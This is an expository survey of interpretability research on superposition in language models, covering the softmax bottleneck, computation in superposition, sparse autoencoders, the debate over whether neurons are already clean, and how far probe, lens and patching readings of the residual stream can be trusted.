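The bias also makes the network lose weak signals. For example, a single feature with a strength of 0.3 reads as zero. The trained networks lengthen their vectors, which can restore the reading of a full-strength feature to 1, but weak signals still shrink or disappear.

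In a transformer, MLP neurons can filter out interference this way when they read from the stream. Attention heads can't when they compute their values, so they copy some of the interference along with the feature.

### Scoring 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers

Next-token prediction also needs overlapping directions. Llama 3 8B calculates about 128,000 logits from a stream of 4,096 numbers, so the token columns in its unembedding matrix can't all be perpendicular. They could still be nearly perpendicular, since the formula for random directions shows that 128,000 of them fit into 4,096 dimensions with all cosines below 0.11. Training may favor more overlap between some columns, because contexts that make "trumpet" likely often make "piano" likely too.

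The limited width also restricts which sets of predictions a model can make, a problem known as the softmax bottleneck. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) consider a table of the true log probability of every token in every context. The model has to reproduce this table with dot products between context vectors and token vectors, each with d numbers. A table built from these dot products has a rank of at most d, so every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows or fewer.

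Because only the differences between logits matter, the required rank can be up to one lower than that of A. The result is a theorem:

if d < rank(A) − 1, the model's probabilities are wrong in at least one context

This holds however powerful the layers before the unembedding are.

Suppose d is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens, with the columns "trumpet" (1, 0), "piano" (0, 1), "drums" (−1, 0) and "violin" (0, −1). A long vector in the direction of any token's column gives that token almost all the probability. But the model can't give "trumpet" and "drums" 50% each. Their logits are h_1 and −h_1, which are equal only if both are zero. The logits of "piano" and "violin" are h_2 and −h_2, and their exponentials sum to at least 2, so "trumpet" and "drums" can't get more than 25% each when their probabilities are equal.

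The bottleneck doesn't prevent a model from ranking any particular token first. Even in two dimensions, the vectors for 128,000 tokens could lie on a circle, and each token would rank first for a vector pointing at it, although this would require extreme numerical precision. The bottleneck does restrict how freely the probabilities of different tokens can vary across contexts.

With 4,096 dimensions and nearly perpendicular columns, a model can easily split probability between a few tokens. If the final vector is 20 times the sum of the columns for "trumpet" and "drums", these two tokens each get a logit of about 20. Interference gives each of the other tokens a logit of around ±0.4, so together they receive less than 0.1% of the probability. Giving thousands of tokens exact and unrelated probabilities is much harder.

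The theorem also doesn't give the size of the errors. Yang and colleagues argue that language has a high rank because what can follow a word depends on many details of the context, but they note that this is hard to prove because nobody knows the true probabilities. To test this, they had a model average the probabilities from several softmaxes, which removes the limit on rank. On a standard benchmark, this lowered the perplexity of a recurrent network from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. The improvement suggests that the bottleneck mattered in models a few hundred dimensions wide, but it is weaker evidence about current transformers, which are often ten times as wide.

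### Computing with overlapping features

A model stores features in the stream, and its layers also have to compute new features from them. Suppose the stream has features for "Michael" and "Jordan" among a million others, and a layer has to compute whether both are present, which is a logical AND. How wide must the stream be for this to be possible, and how many such results can a layer compute?

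*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives thresholds for the width needed to compute the AND of every pair of features from random directions. With 25 of a million features active, its formulas give widths of roughly 4,100 to 6,800, depending on the bias and on how strictly errors are counted. The formulas are exact only in the limit of very large numbers. A stream of ordinary width could therefore come close to holding enough information for all 500 billion pairs. But the calculation uses a separate neuron for each pair, which is more neurons than any model has.

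Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, therefore limit the number of neurons and count the bits needed to specify the task. Choosing the order of N different AND outputs takes about N log N bits. A network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has on the order of n² weights, each with a limited number of bits. If the same architecture must be able to handle any order, N can't grow faster than

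n² / log n

By comparison, n dimensions can store a number of features that grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to their limit. The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to handle every task of this kind, so a particular set of outputs may need fewer neurons.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) shows how a group of neurons can jointly detect whether two features are both active. Each neuron adds up a random selection of features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds only if at least two of them are active. To check whether "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present, you average the outputs of all the neurons that include both. Other active features also set off some of these neurons, but if few features are active at once, this changes the average only a little.

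With extra layers that correct errors, Hänni and colleagues' network can imitate a sparse logical circuit about n^1.5 wide, compared with a near-quadratic width in Adler and Shavit's result. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) relates this difference to how the networks pass on intermediate results. Hänni and colleagues' network keeps approximate values, while Adler and Shavit's rounds them to 0 or 1 after each stage. Shi and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the difference, because the two results also concern different tasks.

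All of these formulas describe very large networks and may be useless at realistic sizes. For example, one of Hänni and colleagues' bounds grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. That power is already about 25 billion for a million features.

Some evidence suggests that training can find such solutions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute values of more features than it had dimensions, with the computation spread across its neurons. In a later experiment, a network with 50 neurons appeared to apply a ReLU to 100 features. But a follow-up study found that the network's advantage came from an unintended mixing of the features in the training target and disappeared without it.

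*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a more convincing example, from a network trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. With squared error, an error of 1 on one feature adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.5 on four features. With the fourth power, it adds as much as errors of 0.5 on sixteen, so the loss penalizes dropping a feature much more heavily relative to making small errors on many. Shi and colleagues report that each feature in the resulting network used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activation pattern to the neurons of another, the output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested.

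Hänni and colleagues also showed that a wide enough layer with suitable random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. A probe may therefore find the AND of two features in a trained model even if the model didn't learn to compute it during training.

### Does superposition explain why wider models predict better?

Language models improve predictably as they grow. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, suggest that decreasing interference is an important reason. They trained a version of the toy model with up to 10,240 features and controlled the amount of superposition by pushing the feature vectors to shrink or to keep a length of about one.

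With little superposition, the toy model represented only the most common features, and the loss came from the features it dropped. How quickly the loss fell with width then depended on how common the rarer features were. With strong superposition, the model represented all features and the loss came mainly from their overlaps. A typical cosine is about 1/√d, and the squared error depends on its square, so

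loss from interference ∝ 1/d

In this case, doubling the width halves the loss. The rule held for many distributions of feature frequency, but not when a few features were far more common than the rest.

Liu and colleagues then examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. The average squared cosine between token vectors in the output matrix fell roughly as 1/d. They also fitted the models' losses with

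loss = C / d^a + a constant for each model family and dataset

and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1. At this value, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width. A separate estimate from the published scaling law for the Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

The match is better evidence against weak superposition than for the full explanation. With token frequencies like those in real text, the toy model with weak superposition would improve very slowly with width, whereas the real models improve faster. But the overlaps in the output matrix only weakly support the full explanation, because random vectors also have an average squared cosine of 1/d. The wider real models were also deeper, so the fit can't separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues argue that the losses from limited width and limited depth should fall at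 similar rates in well-proportioned models, but they didn't measure the two separately.

The theory also treats tokens as the only features, but the stream holds many others that a wider model could store with less interference. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by checking whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the model's width or the feature frequencies.

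## Do real language models use superposition?

Large language models probably use superposition, but most of the evidence is indirect. Experiments with toy models show that training can produce it. To show it in a real residual stream, researchers would need to find more features than dimensions, show that the model can use them separately, and measure the interference between them. For example, if the directions for "jazz" and "tax law" overlap slightly, adding "jazz" to the stream should slightly change the value later layers read along the "tax law" direction.

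Polysemantic neurons aren't enough to show superposition. Like polysemantic coordinates, they can also result from perpendicular feature directions that don't line up with them, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give an example of another cause. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. There are four equally common kinds of text, A to D, and each has its own next token:

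| The neuron turns on for | What the model can predict | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | The right token for A, and a guess among three for the rest | ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | A guess between two tokens every time | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The second neuron is polysemantic and gives the lower loss, so training favours it. Bricken and colleagues also trained real models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That constraint rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several features.

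### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most estimates of how many features a model has come from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a stream vector h using a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. The encoder first calculates a strength for each feature:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · h + b_i)

Here e_i is the direction along which the encoder reads feature i, and b_i is a learned bias. The decoder then multiplies each feature's own direction w_i by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector c:

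ĥ = c + f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × sum of f_i × |w_i|

The first term measures how far the reconstruction ĥ is from the original vector. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most strengths to zero. This term includes the length of w_i because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by combining tiny strengths with very long directions.

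Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the dictionary has three directions, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder reads along the same directions, and c and the biases are zero. If the active features have a strength of 2, the results are:

| Active features | Stream vector | Strengths from the encoder | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
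| First and second | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |

The reconstruction is exact when one feature is active, even though there are more features than coordinates. When two are active, interference between them halves the reconstructed strength of each.

The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too low. For a single feature with true strength s, estimated strength f and a direction of length one, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. Newer designs avoid this. A Top-k autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and leaves strengths above it unchanged.

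More powerful search methods exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might find features the model itself can't read. An autoencoder's encoder works much like an MLP layer, so an MLP could probably read any feature the encoder can.

The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so researchers look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and describe what those texts have in common, or have a language model do this.

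### Dictionaries with millions of features

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Some of its features responded specifically to Arabic script, and others to DNA sequences. These dictionaries describe the MLP's neurons, not the residual stream.

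Templeton and colleagues then used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 11.7 million |

Some of the "dead" features may represent things too rare to occur in 10 million tokens. But the researchers expected better training to reduce their number, so many are probably wasted.

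A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Strengthening features changed the model's output in ways that matched their descriptions, which is evidence that the model can use these directions. Anthropic hasn't published the model's width, but models whose widths are known have thousands or tens of thousands of dimensions, far fewer than the number of features in any of these dictionaries.

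The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the residual stream. The unexplained part could contain rarer features, or information that isn't represented as directions.

Dictionaries for several open models are now public. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists Gemma Scope for Gemma 2, Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. It reports that dictionaries for middle layers usually have 4 to 8 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. Top-k autoencoders commonly allow 32 to 150 active features per token. One dictionary on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, has 24,576 features for the 768-dimensional stream of GPT-2 small, or 32 per dimension.

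### When a dictionary has too many features

A sparse autoencoder can find more features than dimensions even when the model doesn't use superposition. Suppose a model has one direction for "red", (1, 0), and a perpendicular one for "car", (0, 1). A text about a red car gives the stream vector (1, 1). The autoencoder can reconstruct this vector from those two features with a total strength of 2, or from a single "red car" feature along (0.71, 0.71) with a strength of 1.41. Training penalises total strength, so it favours adding the third feature, although the model has only two.

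A dictionary's length is a poor estimate of how many independent features a model has, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no properties have 1,048,576 combinations, which happens to be the size of Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary. That doesn't mean Claude has only twenty features.

The same objection applies to the overlap between token vectors. If the vector for "trumpets" were the vector for "trumpet" plus a direction for plurals, "trumpets" wouldn't need its own feature. Tokens share many properties, so far fewer features than one per token might account for much of the overlap.

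Larger dictionaries tend to split features. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "bank" that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". This example also shows how ordinary ambiguity can look like superposition. A direction that simply represents the word "bank" responds to texts about both money and rivers, so it may seem to mix two unrelated concepts.

A specific feature can also replace a general one on some inputs. A feature for words that start with "s" may stay at zero on "short" because a separate feature for "short" is active instead. Someone using the first feature to detect words that start with "s" would then miss "short".

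A feature can have exactly the right direction and still fail as a detector. Suppose the decoder's direction for "past tense" is correct, but the encoder has a bias of −3 and the feature usually has a strength of 2. The ReLU then usually outputs zero, so the autoencoder usually fails to detect the past tense, even though adding the direction to the stream would still push the model towards it. Researchers can't find this problem by comparing directions, so they also need to check when a feature is active and what happens when they remove it.

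The dictionaries also vary between training runs. When researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed, often fewer than half of the features stay the same, according to Barez and colleagues. Common features with a clear meaning are more stable. Rarer features, which probably make up much of the largest dictionaries, may depend partly on how the autoencoder happened to divide up the stream.

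Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. They accept that dictionaries recover many meaningful directions, but note that such methods can recover them even without superposition.

### Features in models that have learned nothing

If a dictionary describes what a model has learned, an autoencoder trained on a random model should give much worse results. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version of each model, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices and randomised everything else. They also tested each model as it was before training.

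They trained Top-k autoencoders on the residual stream, with 64 features per dimension and 32 active at a time. For 100 features from each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description based on texts that activated the feature. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens.

The random models often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at larger sizes, though the trained model had a clear advantage in Pythia 70M. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran trained models but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token occurred. Scores then fell almost to chance.

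The control suggests why random models do so well. Even with random weights, a given token starts with the same vector every time it appears, and the layers may preserve enough of that vector for an autoencoder to find. A feature can then be accurately described as "active on the word 'trumpet'" even though the model hasn't learned anything about trumpets.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased with depth, as you would expect if later features represent more abstract properties. In random models, it was usually lower and didn't increase in this way, because many features responded to only one or a few tokens.

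These results seriously weaken description scores as evidence of learned features, but they are less of a problem for the superposition hypothesis. A random model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions also has overlapping token vectors, so an autoencoder that finds more directions than dimensions there may be accurate. Heap and colleagues consider this explanation and the possibility that random layers themselves make the stream look more like a sum of sparse features, but they don't settle which is right.

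### Are neurons already clean?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had earlier helped to develop the idea that superposition explains polysemantic neurons, and now believes that researchers misread the evidence. The essay's central claim is that most neurons in large models have one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi quotes these estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B:

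| Share of neuron poles | Result |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. Neurons in models like Qwen3 can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones, so the audit counts each pole separately. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even in those neurons, the two jobs may be unrelated.

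Cammarata accepts that neurons often respond to several things, but argues that these things are usually related. In this view, a neuron starts with one pattern and adds similar ones during training, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead group unrelated things, because features interfere least if they rarely occur together.

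Another neuron responded to "pr", to some encoded characters in web addresses and to some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. One of its neurons responds to both cats and cars, and a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote described it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron does still detect cats and cars, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

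With enough effort, you can find something in common between almost any two things, so a link noticed afterwards is weak evidence. The V-shape explanation has stronger evidence because it also fits other images. The neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it.

### From 1.7% to 70%

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata also examined 500 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL and estimated that about 70% have one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the same model's 307,200 neurons. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because with 500 neurons it would usually change the new figure by no more than about 4 percentage points.

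But the two figures measure different things. The 1.7% is the 5,203 neurons whose written explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in their activity. A neuron can fail this test and still respond mainly to one feature. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on one token in a thousand, always in response to the same feature, and is equally likely to be −0.5 or 0.5 on every other token. The response to the feature contributes about 0.1 to the variance (10² × 0.001), and the other activations contribute about 0.25. Explaining the response to the feature perfectly would account for only about 29% of the variance.

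This neuron counts as clean if its weak activations are noise, because the explanation is then complete for practical purposes. But if the model also uses them, they could carry other features in superposition, which an audit focused on strong activations would miss. HeadTopics notes that the Qwen3-32B percentages also depend on the thresholds used.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as saying the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

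For "iy" and "do it yourself", the disagreement is partly about how to describe the neuron. The two are related through "diy", so Cammarata can describe them as one function with an offshoot. But this neuron alone doesn't give a later layer enough information to determine which of them occurred in the text. To predict what the model will do next, you may need to know which one occurred, or which other neurons distinguish them.

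Nanda also worries that even a good explanation of a neuron may be incomplete. A neuron for pointed objects could have a completely different effect when a neuron for socks is also active. Examining neurons one at a time wouldn't reveal this.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper that will also cover much larger models, such as Kimi K3. A detailed account of the audit's method for judging whether a neuron has one main job would help settle the disagreement.

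Superposition in MLPs also remains possible in principle. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of an MLP with 8,192 neurons, of which only a few can be active at once. The smaller MLP matched the original closely, with a normalised squared error of 0.078. The superposition hypothesis requires dense layers to be capable of this. But the smaller MLP was trained only to copy a sparse one, so the result doesn't show that ordinary language models develop in the same way.

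### How many neurons does an answer need?

In an experiment from Goodfire's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 related neurons lowered the probability of "Scar" to 24%, and the model answered "Simba" instead. When the researchers removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was still 91%.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. The questions had two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations at the end of the prompt with those from a question about the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". A trial counted as a success if the model then gave "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar".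 Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, Yavuz could test all of them:

| Model | Successes with all 12 neurons | Fewest neurons needed, depending on the question | Questions where two separate groups each worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Replacing 12 random neurons never changed the answer in this way. But substituting activations from unrelated two-step questions also removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead in a typical case. So part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than from inserting "Simba".

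In another test, Qwen3 0.6B chose between two possible capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons, but they apparently held no information about the particular country.

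Although neither test measures superposition directly, they show that an interpretable neuron provides only part of an explanation. If two separate groups of neurons can each change an answer, you can understand one group perfectly and still wrongly predict what removing it would do.

### What clean neurons would mean for the stream

The dispute is about MLP neurons. Because of the rotation argument, the stream's coordinates would probably be polysemantic even if every neuron were clean.

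Neurons that each have one clear meaning might even strengthen the case for superposition in the stream. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a stream of 1,600 coordinates. If 70% of them each had a different meaning, they would add about 215,000 meanings to the stream, or 134 per coordinate, so their directions would have to overlap. This would be superposition if later layers could read those meanings separately, but not if most of the neurons wrote combinations of a much smaller set of features.

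A single coordinate can contribute very little to a feature. For example, one feature in the GPT-2 small dictionary on Neuronpedia raises the logits of "clean" and "liness". Its direction has a length of one, and the largest of its 768 coordinates is only 0.11, or 0.5% of the sum of their absolute values. The largest coordinate of a random direction would be about the same size.

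## How far can a reading of the stream be trusted?

A reading of the residual stream can support several claims, and each needs its own evidence. For example, Gemma 3 4B completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the J-lens shows "Texas" in the stream at "Dallas". That reading alone doesn't establish whether the model uses "Texas" to find "Austin" or would have reached the answer without it.

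| Claim | Suitable evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" is present | A probe or lens finds it here, but not in similar prompts about other states | The probe may have learned something that merely occurs together with Texas |
| The model uses "Texas" | Replacing it with "California" changes the answer to "Sacramento" | The edit may work by a route the model doesn't normally use |
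| The model is about to output "Texas" | The logit lens ranks it first in the last layers | The word may be there for a later position |
| "Texas" is absent | Several methods miss it here but find it in prompts known to contain it | Every method misses some kinds of information |

### Is the information present?

A probe can find an answer that the model doesn't give. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, 80 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The prompts contradicted common sense, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models answered correctly 35% to 53% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. A linear probe on the stream at the end of the prompt recovered the right answer at least 97% of the time.

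The researchers trained the probe only on questions that agree with common sense, so it couldn't have memorised those that don't. A probe trained on shuffled answers scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower. The logit lens was right only 50% to 58% of the time, so someone relying on it would have missed the signal.

It is less certain that the probe reads the answer itself. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label it learned is partly confounded with the format of the question. When they trained a probe on one phrasing and tested it on another, its accuracy averaged only 67%. They therefore rely on a stricter set of questions that separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. In Qwen2.5 14B, the probe and the model's own answers were both right on all of these questions, which supports the probe but doesn't show a gap between what the model represents and what it answers.

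Changing the answer format gives better evidence that the models have the information. On the questions that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5 7B was right 26% of the time when it answered yes or no, and 99% of the time when it chose between two labelled arrows, one from cause to effect and one from effect to cause. The second format may be easier, because the model only has to choose which way the arrow points.

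### Does the model use it?

To find out whether a model uses information in the stream, researchers have to change that information and see whether the predictions change. Ding and Zhang compared pairs of questions in which cause and effect had swapped places, and found the main direction along which the stream differed within pairs. Removing this direction near the end of Qwen2.5 7B's 28 layers reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions by 96%, while removing a random direction had no measurable effect.

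The test partly builds in this result, because the stream at the last position is mostly a prediction this late in the model, and the researchers chose the direction along which the pairs differed most. They also used commonsense questions here rather than the questions the models got wrong. Pushing the stream along the direction didn't reliably change the wrong answers. "Unexpressed" probably describes the information better than "unused".

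The Dallas prompt provides a clearer case of information that is readable but apparently unused. Zahedi and colleagues found "Texas" at two positions in Gemma 3 4B, first at "Dallas" and later at "is", the last token. They replaced the state with a different one at each position and counted how often the model answered with the new state's capital:

| Where they replaced the state | New capital as the answer |
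|---|---|
| At the city | 92% |
| At the last token | At most 8% |

In the Dallas prompt, replacing "Texas" with "California" at the last token made the model answer "California" instead of giving its capital, "Sacramento". The model seems to work out the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the "Dallas" token.

A failed edit can also mean that the researchers chose the wrong direction. The logit lens and the J-lens each have a direction for every word, and the two are nearly perpendicular in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. In a test with countries and capitals, each was good for a different purpose:

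| Edit | Logit lens direction | J-lens direction |
|---|---|---|
| Make the last position output a chosen capital | Works from layer 7 | Works from layer 28 |
| Replace the country at its own position in layer 20 | Changes the answer to match in 2% of cases | Changes it in 73% |

At the last position, the logit lens direction can carry a word almost directly to the output. Later layers usually turn the J-lens direction into the word, so it is better for changing what those layers work with. If you tried only the logit lens direction at the country's position, you might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the country there.

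### When an edit works by the wrong route

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Suppose an internal vector has three coordinates, and a feature is either 1 or −1:

- The first coordinate equals the feature, but no later component reads it.
- The second is always zero in normal runs, but later components would respond to it.
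- The third also equals the feature, and later components read it.

The output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. If the feature is 1, the vector is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. If the feature is −1, the vector is (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1.

Suppose you look for the feature along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves out the third coordinate. The two vectors' readings are 0.71 and −0.71, so the direction appears to encode the feature. To give the first vector the second one's reading, you subtract (1, 1, 0) and get (0, −1, 1). The output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as if you had changed the feature.

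But the third coordinate, the only one the model really uses, is still 1. The edit has combined a coordinate that varies but has no effect with what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway, a coordinate that has an effect but never varies. They found such cases in the MLPs of GPT-2 models, where many patterns of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers some intuitively correct explanations. They attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

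You can check for the problem without settling the definition by patching each part of the direction separately. In the example, patching either of the first two coordinates alone changes nothing, because no component reads the first and the second is zero in both runs. Patching the third alone changes the output from 1 to −1. If a direction works only as a combination of parts that each do nothing alone, the model probably doesn't normally use it.

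### Is the model about to say it?

A word in a lens readout may be the next token, a later word or an intermediate step that never appears in the output. The J-lens mixes all three by design. The logit lens in the last few layers is a better guide to the next token, although you could read the model's output instead.

An answer can be readable long before the model writes it. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B 400 questions and told it to reason step by step. For the 258 questions it answered correctly, they checked whether a lens ranked the answer first anywhere in the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning:

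| Type of question | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% | 92% |
| Two facts in sequence | 39% | 43% |
| Several logical steps | 53% | 63% |
| Putting objects in order | 7% | 5% |

Searching every layer and position gives an answer many chances to appear, so the researchers also searched for plausible wrong answers. These ranked first in at most 5% of cases for the first three types, but in 16% to 20% for the ordering puzzles. The model therefore often seems to have an answer before it writes its reasoning, except in the puzzles. The researchers didn't change the early answer, so the model may have worked it out again in the written steps.

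Even when a model is about to output a single word, its final logits contain much more than that word. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, gave models an image and asked whether it contained a certain object, to be answered in one word. They then trained linear probes to read other properties of the image. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B:

| What the probe reads | Object's colour | Object's shape | Object's size | Average error in the number of other objects |
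|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Best layer of the residual stream | 85% | 100% | 89% | 0.6 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 37% | 56% | 1.8 |
| About 70 top logits | 85% | 98% | 81% | 1.3 |

The top two logits, for "Yes" and "No", contained almost none of this information. About 70 logits were enough to recover the object's colour as accurately as from the best layer of the stream. The probes could also recover properties that weren't in the question, such as the object's size when the question included only its colour and shape.

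This makes sense because each of the 70 logits is a reading of the final stream vector along a different direction. If the direction for "red" overlaps slightly with the directions for many tokens, a red object shifts all of their logits a little, and a probe can combine the small shifts.

Some companies let users see the 20 highest logits. When Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated this restriction, probes still identified the colour 37% to 48% of the time. Someone with no access to the residual stream can therefore recover some of what it contains, including details the model wasn't asked about.

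### Can a reading show that something is absent?

If a concept doesn't appear in the J-lens readout, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't using it. The lens can't show a concept that takes several tokens to write, such as "photosynthesis", and its readout is mostly noise in the first third of Claude's layers.

The J-lens also misses some ordinary words. In another test with Gemma 3 4B, the model had to give the opposite of a word or translate it into French. At layer 4, the J-lens ranked the word only about 200th at the word's own position, although it ranks a country first or second almost from the start. Replacing the word with another along J-lens directions almost never worked. But when Zahedi and colleagues copied the whole stream vector from a prompt with a different word, the answer changed to match that word in 80% to 88% of cases.

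The information was therefore present, and the model used it. The researchers suggest that the J-lens read it poorly because the lens averages a word's effects across contexts. A country's name has a similar effect in most contexts, but a word like "flat", with 24 senses in the WordNet dictionary, has different effects that partly cancel out. Words with more senses did tend to rank lower. Their meaning became readable only around layer 16, once the model had used the context.

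A linear probe has a different weakness because it can miss information that depends on a combination of features. Copying the whole vector avoids both problems because it doesn't require a direction. If you replace the vector at "Dallas" with the one from a prompt about Oakland and the answer stays the same, later components probably don't depend on the difference between the two cities at that point. But the vector may still encode the city, and the model may already have copied that information elsewhere.

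Even a successful J-lens reading leaves out how concepts relate to each other. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of "spider", "legs" and "eight" appearing together. These words alone don't show whether the model represents a spider with eight legs or eight spiders.

### Independent tests of the Jacobian lens

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in an independent test on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which measured how highly each lens ranked the model's eventual top token. It did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and about the same at the remaining layer. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference.

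The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on the next token, which it isn't meant to predict, and also on tokens up to five positions ahead, where it might have had an advantage. In GPT-2 small, it typically gave those tokens thousands of times less probability. The gap was smaller in GPT-2 medium, but still large.

The test also showed that ranks can be a misleading way to judge a lens, because a lens can get good ranks by favouring common tokens regardless of the text. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix made it beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but the altered lens's top token was always one of nine tokens, all of them common filler such as commas.

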